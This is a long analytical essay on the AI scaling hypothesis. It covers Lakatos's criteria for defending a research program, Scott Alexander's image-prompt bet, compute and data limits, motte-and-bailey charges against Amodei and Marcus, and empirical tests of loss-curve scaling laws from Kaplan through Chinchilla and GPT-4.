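### Success in the limit and the next step

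As nost argued, knowing that enough scale will eventually work is not enough to know whether the next feasible step will. A loss curve with a floor, L(C) = E + a / C^α, where C is compute and E is the floor, shows how far away success could be. Suppose an ability appears once the distance to the floor has shrunk to a tenth of its present size. Compute must then grow by a factor of 10^(1/α), which is about 5 million if α is 0.15 and 10²⁰ if α is 0.05. If the ability appears only at a hundredth of the present distance, the factors become about 2 × 10¹³ and 10⁴⁰. The ability is guaranteed in the limit in all four cases, but nobody will ever pay for the compute in most of them. Researchers can estimate α from smaller models, but they have no comparable way to find out in advance how low the loss must go before a given ability appears.

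Before GPT-3, Gwern had worried that there might not be enough text and that models might have to grow by 100 orders of magnitude. Gwern compared pretraining to AIXI, an algorithm that solves AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3 removed most of these doubts. Gwern calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by roughly 30 percent, but still did not know what abilities this would bring.

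nost also questioned how much GPT-3 had gained from its size. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the prompts were hiding most of GPT-3's ability, nost argued, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little. A higher score from a larger model might also mean only that it was better at guessing what the prompt asked for. Later models have made this doubt about past gains hard to sustain. It remains true that each promise about the next tenfold increase needs its own evidence, and that "it will work eventually" is not such evidence.

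### When the defense is legitimate

Astronomers once defended Copernicus in much the same way. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* entry recounts that nobody observed this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. His defenders were right to answer that telescopes were not yet good enough, because the shift was real but too small for any instrument to detect before 1838.

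It was also more than an excuse, because each failed search for a shift of a given size showed that the stars must be at least a certain distance away. Meanwhile the theory was succeeding elsewhere, for example in predicting the phases of Venus, which Galileo saw in 1610.

In Lakatos's account of science, a research program has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. For believers in scaling, the hard core might be that present methods are enough for AGI, and the belt would include estimates of how much compute each ability needs. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970) allows such adjustments but judges the whole series of them. A series is progressive if each revision predicts something new and unexpected and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise.

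An advocate can therefore legitimately defend the hypothesis by predicting that models built with the same methods will stop making this mistake by 10²⁷ operations, provided that the prediction comes before the result and skeptics expect otherwise. If the advocate instead raises the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and then to 10²⁷ after each model fails, the defence adds only a larger number. The third threshold might still be correct, but the earlier failures give no reason to think so.

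Lakatos held that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", so critics can't overturn the scaling program just by listing its failures. They also need a rival theory that predicts new facts. If they respond to each solved problem only by finding another that models can't solve yet, their own series of objections is degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

### The wager on image prompts

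In June 2022 OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could not follow complicated instructions. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such errors. A reader named Vitor replied that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI, because a system would need an internal model of the world to solve it.

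They bet $100 on five prompts, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a raven with a key in its mouth. Alexander gives the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle disputes.

Alexander claimed victory after only three months, based on images from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and the data-labeling company Surge AI had its staff check the images. They rejected two of the three that Alexander had counted as successes, because one llama's bell looked more like a globe and one farmer did not look enough like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

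| Date | Model | Prompts passed, out of 5 | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

The wager was a good test in that its terms specified the failures, the pass mark and the deadline in advance, and the other side thought success very unlikely. But they did not specify a scale. Surge AI described Alexander's position as being that bigger "but not fundamentally different" models would fix the errors, yet the terms allowed any model, regardless of how it was built.

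Scale alone did not win the bet. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), GPT-4o's image generator differs fundamentally from the DALL-E series. DALL-E is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. GPT-4o's generator is autoregressive, so it predicts an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, and it is part of the language model itself. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) also credits joint training on images and text, followed by "aggressive post-training", and reports that GPT-4o can handle 10 to 20 objects in a picture, where other systems struggle with 5 to 8.

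The switch to autoregression may not have been essential. Google's Imagen 3, a diffusion model, had probably reached the pass mark six months earlier, and the post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four out of five. Larger models may well have contributed to both results, but the wager cannot show how much because nobody compared a small and a large model built in the same way. It is good evidence against Vitor's claim that the task was AI-complete, but much weaker evidence that the models succeeded because they were larger.

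Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered this kind of composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. He also found new failures within minutes. GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Marcus then predicted, as Lakatos would ask a critic to do, that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That date has not arrived, but the standard of difficulty keeps rising. Willison (2026) posted a picture in April from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle.

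### A gain that came late

Alexander also made a narrower forecast, which failed. In *My Bet* he predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and that it would solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 came out on time, in 2023, but it passed only two of the five prompts when Surge AI's staff tested it in January 2024. Prediction market users had also been optimistic, giving a 62 percent chance that some model would win the bet by the end of 2023.

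Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that nine of the ten pictures of a cat in a top hat were correct, but that the model still could not draw bells on tails or foxes in lipstick. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reported similar results from a broader test, in which people judged whether pictures matched their prompts. DALL-E 3 was clearly better than DALL-E 2 at showing relations between objects. It did much worse when a prompt reversed the usual roles (often making the scene unlikely) or combined two relations.

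Even the partial gain is hard to attribute to size. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that DALL-E 2 had 3.5 billion parameters, fewer than the original DALL-E's 12 billion, and that OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95 percent synthetic captions. Better captions can make a large difference by themselves. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion further on captions written by another model, and the share of its pictures that human raters judged successful rose from 29 to 48 percent.

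Alexander could fairly keep waiting after DALL-E 3 failed, because the wager had set a later deadline from the start. If he had lost in June 2025 and then said that the real test was 2028, that would have been an ad hoc defense. His forecast of what DALL-E 3 could do was wrong.

### How far compute and data can go

An advocate can't keep asking for a larger model forever, because money, chips, electricity and data are all limited. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper as well as a person would need 10³⁵ operations and about 100,000 times more data than was available.

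At six operations per parameter per token and 20 training tokens per parameter, a training run of 10³⁵ operations would use about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. If developers keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters, data grows with the square root of compute, so each hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the data.

Patel's Believer replies that developers could scale up GPT-4 by 10,000 times before the cost reached 1 percent of world GDP. Costs have risen since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for a frontier run at about $500 million, so 1 percent of world GDP (very roughly $1.2 trillion) would pay for about 2,400 such runs. If, purely for illustration, a dollar buys four times as much compute in 2030 as it does now, the largest run that year could use about 10,000 times the compute of a frontier run today on a budget of 1 percent of world GDP, or 80 times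 on a budget of $10 billion, the top of the report's range for the next generation. An advocate who answers each failure with "ten times more" could therefore do so about four times on the larger budget, but not quite twice on the smaller one. Shortages of chips or electricity could lower both figures.

Alexander's comparison with the brain implies that if a model with 100 trillion parameters still made the same mistakes, they could not be blamed on its being smaller than a brain. At 20 tokens per parameter, training that model would take 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, about 4 million times as many operations as GPT-3 took. If no one can afford to train it, the defence will survive only because it has not been tested.

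The data limit has turned out to be less rigid than the Skeptic thought. In 2023 the Skeptic could object that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities rather than bring out hidden ones. Reasoning models have since made large gains from it, and they can practice on problems with checkable answers instead of relying on more human text. The post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes them as still fundamentally language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". Whether adding reinforcement learning counts as scaling up present methods depends on which methods the advocate listed beforehand. Patel forecast a 70 percent chance of AGI by 2040 from scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together, so AGI could arrive by then even if present methods alone would run into every one of these ceilings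 first.

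## The charge of retreating from a bold claim to a safe one

Critics also accuse advocates of switching between claims, which is a different charge from defending the same claim by always asking for a larger model. They say advocates promise that scale will produce general intelligence, retreat to the claim that loss falls smoothly with scale when someone objects, and return to the promise once the objection has passed. Philosophers call this pattern motte-and-bailey.

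### What a motte-and-bailey is

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name "motte and bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, which is easy to defend but dark and damp. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected by little more than a ditch. People live in the bailey, run to the tower when attackers press hard, and come back out when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the exciting claim that supporters want to hold but can't defend well, and the motte is the dull but defensible claim they retreat to when challenged.

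Shackel was attacking postmodernism, which he thought survived by "systematic vacillation" between a bold claim and a safe one. Alexander helped popularize the term "motte and bailey" in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). He used the slogan "reality is socially constructed" as an example. Its safe meaning is that people see the world through their society's categories, so one person may call a bluish green "blue" and another "green".

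Shackel calls an ambiguous sentence a Troll's Truism if it is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on the other. "Scaling works" comes close, because it is true if it means that loss falls as compute grows and exciting if it means that more compute will produce AGI. However, nobody has shown the second reading to be false.

Switching claims protects a theory from refutation, because its supporters can answer any contrary evidence by saying they meant only the safe version. Boudry and Braeckman (2011) add in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* that a skilled pseudoscientist may even use the ambiguity to accuse critics of misrepresentation. More compute could still produce AGI even if every advocate had argued for it dishonestly, so Shackel's view that diagnosing such a switch is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine is too strong for scaling.

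### The charge against advocates of scaling

The closest published versions of the charge come from four writers, none of whom uses Shackel's phrase.

In June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI scaling myths" in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that scaling laws describe only perplexity, a way of expressing loss, and that no comparable regularity governs the new abilities that users care about. They therefore called it "a complete misinterpretation" to cite the laws as a reason to expect ever more capable models. Here they were objecting to an inference from the safe claim to the bold one. They also accused AI companies' chief executives of an actual retreat, from predicting AGI in three years to "watering down" what they meant by AGI. They named no executive and quoted no statements, so a reader can't check this accusation.

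Marcus made a different complaint in November 2024, in an essay with "shell game" in its title. Reports were spreading that large unreleased models had fallen short of expectations, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had just announced "the emergence of a new scaling law" for inference compute. Marcus objected that there were now supposedly three laws, for pretraining, post-training and inference, and that the word "scaling" had lost most of its meaning. He said it had gone from meaning that developers could predict a model's performance almost exactly from its data and compute to meaning "I think it will get better, not sure how much". He argued that this vague version could not justify the very specific and expensive investments that the exact one had.

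Marcus overstated what the original scaling laws predicted. Kaplan and colleagues predicted loss, and forecasts of performance on a named test, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, were rarer. His criticism of the new "law" was better supported. OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, showed that extra inference compute helped with some problems and not others, and on some tasks o1 did no better than GPT-4. Nadella was also more candid than the essay suggests. Marcus reported a few months later that Nadella had told the same conference that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and that some skepticism about them was healthy.

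The most measured version of this charge comes from Beren, who believes that scaling works. In August 2026 he wrote that since GPT-3 the meaning of "scaling" had shifted from increasing parameters to increasing compute, data and data quality, and then to reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning and inference compute. Clear laws exist only for the relation between a model's parameters, the amount of data from one fixed source, and the loss on held-out text from that source. Even after the success of reasoning models, he noted, no public law for reinforcement learning is as widely accepted. People nevertheless treat all these kinds of scaling as if they followed a proven law. Beren didn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and he found it unsurprising that more compute and data help in many ways.

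These complaints involve two different safe claims. For Narayanan, Kapoor and Beren, the safe claim is the loss version, which is narrow but exact enough to be refuted. In Marcus's essay, the safe claim is that models will improve by some unstated amount if developers increase something, a claim that almost no result could refute.

### Three replies

One reply is that nobody has retreated, because different people hold different versions of the hypothesis. This reply has some merit. Alexander, for example, was not retreating from de Freitas's claim when he defended a narrower one. De Freitas declared in 2022 that "The Game is Over!", and a few weeks later Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, defended only "a version of the scaling hypothesis: GPT-like AIs get better with scale".

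Shackel considered this reply in a 2014 post on the blog Practical Ethics. He distinguished a motte-and-bailey doctrine, which is a set of claims, from the fallacies people commit with it, the crudest of which is "Motte, therefore Bailey". A fallacy is a fault in a single argument, so it is unfair to assemble one from different people's remarks. But people who say they hold the same doctrine are open to criticism if some advance the bold claim while relying on others to defend the safe one. Whether this criticism applies to scaling depends on whether its proponents share one doctrine. A researcher who uses Kaplan and colleagues' formula to plan a training run is not committed to believing that scaling will lead to AGI. An executive who raises money for AGI and cites the formula as the reason to expect it is a fairer target.

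A second reply is that scientists normally widen a research program after it succeeds. Lakatos would agree, provided that each extension makes new predictions and some of them come true. The proposal that performance also rises with inference compute is a new claim and needs its own measurements. The fault Beren describes is using the old measurements to give the new claim credibility.

Alexander has since widened the claim much further. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argued that new paradigms have let scaling continue whenever an old one stopped turning compute into results efficiently. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the ideas they already have, after which "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". Because this claim allows for any new method, it is no longer the claim that present methods are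 enough. Several years without progress would still count against it. But it is a forecast about the whole field of AI, so evidence for it is not evidence that language models alone will reach AGI.

The third reply is that the broad claim is not a later invention. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and cofounded the AI company Anthropic, gave this answer in February 2026 in an interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel observed that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei replied that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It said that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things:

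- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal through reinforcement learning
- two items to do with keeping the computation numerically stable

### Checking the dates

Amodei placed the document in 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. The discrepancy matters little here, because either date is before Kaplan and colleagues' paper and long before reasoning models. A bigger weakness is that Amodei was describing the contents from memory many years later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, did not think that Amodei had rewritten the past, but his opinion is not a dated record.

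A timeline that OpenAI published during its dispute with Elon Musk gives some support. It says the company realized in early 2017 that it "would need billions of dollars for the compute to build AGI". That year OpenAI was also working on a reinforcement learning system for the video game Dota. So people there probably connected AGI with large amounts of compute, and not only for language models, before anyone had published a scaling law for them. But the timeline too is retrospective, and it records a belief that compute was necessary, not that it was sufficient.

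The general-intelligence version of the scaling hypothesis dates back to at least 2020, when Gwern's essay gave the clearest early statement of it. The evidence that the hypothesis included reinforcement learning from the start is weaker but plausible, and the evidence that it included inference compute is weaker still. None of Amodei's seven items mentions inference compute specifically, although "raw compute" is broad enough to include almost any computation.

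A perfect record of early statements could rebut the accusation that advocates invented the broad claim later to cover a failure. It would not rebut the charge of motte-and-bailey, which requires someone to have held the bold claim all along, and an old document asserting that claim is evidence that someone did.

### The counter-charge

Online commenters have used Shackel's phrase against Marcus himself. They complain that he spent years calling large language models (LLMs) the wrong approach and now says an LLM that runs Python code is what he wanted all along.

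Marcus advocates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules, as ordinary software does. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM in June 2025, he called it "truly embarrassing" that LLMs could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Researchers at Apple had found that the models did no better when given the solution procedure. A month later, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus credited the symbolic component when newer models did well with tools such as a code interpreter.

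Marcus's largest claim of this kind concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which combines an LLM with a conventional program, often called a harness, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. After the source code leaked, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which he considered classical symbolic AI. He concluded in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic".

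The leak shows that the harness contains a lot of ordinary code, but not that this code explains the improvement. Testing that would require running the same harness with a weaker model and the same model with a simpler harness. GPT-2 would presumably be useless in any harness. Neuro-symbolic AI is also a very wide category, a "broad church", as Belle and Marcus acknowledge in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. If it includes any system that combines a neural network with rule-based code, it includes nearly every AI product, and Marcus's prediction that the field would need such systems could hardly have failed.

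Formal verification raises the same problem. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, to a "symbolic AI solving system" called Lean, and to Lean's library of over two million lines of mathematics. Lean mainly checks proofs, though, so someone or something must still find them. Marcus had raised this point in October about other results, from OpenAI. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he asked whether the model had produced each proof in one go for Lean to verify afterward or had worked back and forth with Lean. A proof written in one go would be much stronger evidence of the neural network's ability.

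Marcus answers the counter-charge by saying that he never rejected deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and his writing from 2018 supports him. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published that year, said that the field did not need to abandon deep learning but should treat it as one tool among many. He also recommended that year building "microprocessor-like operations" into neural networks, which is close to giving a model a code interpreter. In 2026 Marcus complained that many people misremember his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He wrote that it had argued that scaling LLMs alone would not lead to AGI and that the field would need symbolic tools.

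Marcus was also predicting something that not everyone believed. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding a symbolic element "is probably a mistake". It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Marcus deserves some credit for predicting the spread of tools, though less than he claims.

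### Applying a test to Amodei and Marcus

The charge is fair only if the same person made both the bold claim and the safe one, in dated statements whose wording others can check. The person must also have retreated to the safe claim when challenged, then asserted the bold one again without new evidence. This return to the bold claim distinguishes a motte-and-bailey from a change of mind, which is usually to a person's credit.

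Amodei has blurred the two claims. At a 2025 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he called what his group had noticed in 2019 and 2020 "scaling laws, or the scaling hypothesis", as if the two were the same. But he did not retreat when Patel challenged him in 2026. Even the claim he labeled the weaker of two was bold, a 90 percent chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also said it might fail on tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

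His evidence was narrower than his conclusion. He cited steady gains on mathematics contests and other tasks as developers did more reinforcement learning, then argued for general ability by analogy with pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow set of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and generalized better. He expects the same improvement as reinforcement learning covers more tasks. The analogy may be wrong, but it gives a reason to believe the bold claim beyond the truth of the safe one.

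Patel's interview also contains something closer to a retreat. Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. He now said that this had happened "at least at some places", and that people had wrongly taken it to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. The qualification narrows the forecast. But he openly called the share of code a weak criterion and said that he still expected demand for engineers to fall, as a separate and later step. On these statements, Amodei doesn't meet the test's third condition, so the charge against him is not justified.

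Whether the charge fits Marcus is a closer call. He has claimed for years that pure scaling would not reach AGI, while making concessions, such as allowing in 2025 that scaling "may be part of the solution". But in July 2024 he made a bolder claim in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024), writing that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not disappear completely. That has not happened. According to Amodei, Anthropic's yearly revenue alone rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

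In May 2026 Marcus (2026) called Claude Code's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". Taken literally, "everything" includes his 2024 forecast that generative AI would flame out. The success of a product built on an LLM is evidence against that forecast. If he defends the boast by pointing to his modest claim about pure scaling, he is using a safe claim to protect a bold one. But a boast on social media is weak evidence, and his explanation of what he had meant concerned the 2022 essay, not the 2024 forecast. The case would be clear only if he withdrew the forecast when challenged and then made it again.

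## Tests of the loss curve

Researchers have tested the loss version more strictly than any other version, and parts of it have failed, though it is usually treated as the safe claim in disputes about scaling. It suits controlled experiments because a laboratory can train hundreds of small models that differ only in size or amount of data, fit a curve to their losses, and then train a larger model to see whether its loss falls on the curve.

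### The formula with a floor

The usual formula is

L(C) = E + A / C^a

where C is training compute, L is the loss in nats per token and E is the floor. The rest of the formula is the gap between the model and the floor. A sets the size of the gap, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. If a is 0.15, for example, ten times the compute removes about 29 percent of the gap.

The floor is above zero because text can't be predicted with certainty. After "She was born in", many towns and years are possible, however well the reader knows English. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets E as the entropy of the data, meaning the average loss of the best possible predictor, and the gap between a model's loss and E as what the model still has to learn. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026)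 reaches the same floor by considering how loss falls as context grows. A predictor that knows only how common each token is has a high loss. Each further token of context lowers the loss a little, and it approaches a limit set by the language itself.

A power law without a floor must eventually fail, because its predicted loss falls toward zero and so drops below the entropy of the data. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 nats, the true floor is 1.80 nats, and the exponent is 0.05. The predicted loss then drops below the floor when compute has grown by a factor of about 27,000.

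Well before that point, the two kinds of curve can look almost the same. At 1, 10 and 100 times the starting compute, this pure power law gives 3.00, 2.67 and 2.38 nats. A curve with a floor of 1.80, whose gap above the floor shrinks by about 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, gives 3.00, 2.64 and 2.38. At a million times the starting compute, the pure power law gives 1.50 and the curve with a floor gives 1.94. Success over a hundredfold range is therefore weak evidence about a millionfold range, so a test of the loss version has to state its range. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

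Henighan and colleagues directly observed the loss curve flattening in models of 8-by-8-pixel images. They fitted a minimum loss of 3.13 nats, and their billion-parameter models came close to it. For language, they could not yet find a meaningful minimum, even with data from the largest models of 2020.

### Kaplan's curve and its predicted end

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion (not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, so a model's size mattered far more than its shape. Besides the exponent of 0.050 for compute, they fitted exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data.

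"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded from its fitted loss curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended the curve well beyond the range of these experiments. It reports results for eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and finds "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law" after two more orders of magnitude of compute. At GPT-3's compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats, and the formula later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The two groups of models learned from different text, so the closeness is partly luck, but the loss clearly still followed a power law.

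Kaplan and colleagues had also calculated where their own formulas would have to fail. Under their advice, data grows so slowly with compute (C) that the loss of a model limited by its data would fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute formula predicts C^−0.050. The predicted loss therefore eventually drops below the lowest loss the data allows. They put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, announced four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the compute at their estimated crossing.

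### Chinchilla

The next large model tested against the trend was DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days of compute. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot of loss against size, but Gopher "noticeably deviates" from it. The trend held on a collection of books but was far off on a set of summaries. The paper suggested that either Gopher had trained on too little text for its size or the power law no longer held at this scale. This is an example of Duhem's problem, since the deviation could be due to a wrong auxiliary assumption or to a failure of the law itself.

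Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, also from DeepMind, produced strong evidence for too little text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
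2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The losses formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term is the penalty for a limited model, and the third is the penalty for limited data.

All three methods indicated that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a developer should use roughly three times as many parameters and three times as much data. By this estimate, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget.

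Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the claim by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. On a Wikipedia test set, its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss in nats) was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, or a loss of 1.97 nats against 2.05. They acknowledged that because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, its training data might have included more of the test passages, but it also did better than Gopher on most of their other tests.

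Hoffmann and colleagues traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistake partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that a run finishes with small adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, set for about 130 billion tokens, and read off losses partway through. A run scheduled to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the method undervalued training on smaller amounts of data and distorted the estimate of how best to split compute between model size and data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and small models were a poor guide to the best split for large ones.

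Chinchilla refuted Kaplan and colleagues' recommended split of compute between parameters and data, and the claim that their curve showed how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. It did not refute the more basic claim that loss falls smoothly as parameters and data grow. Blaming the training recipe was a legitimate defense in Lakatos's sense because it implied that a smaller model trained on more data would beat Gopher, which Chinchilla did.

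The case for the predicted breakdown also became much weaker. If data grows as the square root of compute, Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent implies that the data-limited loss falls as about C^−0.048. That is almost as fast as their compute curve, so the two curves cross only at a far larger amount of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also noticed a slight bend in their results, which suggested that with large amounts of compute the best models might be even smaller than they had estimated.

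### An error in the replacement

The replacement also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate the third method. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 data points from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its color. They then fitted the same formula to these points.

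| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 nats | 1.82 nats |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Recommended tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The original paper contained warning signs. Its formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. They also gave one exponent an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455. Estimating it that precisely would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500.

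Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program stopped before it found the best fit because it averaged the errors over all the data points instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse, because it increases the data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The replication refuted the published constants but strengthened the main finding, because all three methods now agreed that model size and training data should grow at roughly equal rates. The form of the equation also fit the runs, except for five that had used very little data for their size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the practical advice held when the inputs to the analysis changed. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less universal, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which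 better data favored fewer tokens per parameter.

A change of 0.13 nats in the floor is large compared with what is left to gain. With GPT-3's compute split optimally between model size and training data, the corrected formula puts the loss only about 0.18 nats above the floor.

### Predictions made before the result

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used the same training method and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit, without any partial results, to predict the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve.

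This was a risky prediction. Suppose the largest of the small models had a loss 1 nat above the floor. With 10,000 times more compute, that gap would shrink to 0.25 nats if the exponent were 0.15, and to 0.33 nats if it were 0.12. A modest error in the exponent would therefore have been visible, and anyone who expected scaling to stall would have predicted a much larger miss.

This result is still weaker evidence than it could have been, because OpenAI did not publish the constants, the amount of compute or the size of the error. Outsiders have to trust its account of the prediction's accuracy and timing. A company is also less likely to publicize a failed prediction. The result supports the loss version for one family of models over four orders of magnitude of compute, and a bend in the curve beyond that range would not contradict this result.

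*Predict before you train* (2026) describes a smaller test with published numbers. The researchers trained models on data from jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. They fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then trained five more models with up to 113 times that much compute. All five losses were within 1 percent of the prediction. However, the test did not involve language, and its largest run used 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

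### How far to trust a fitted exponent

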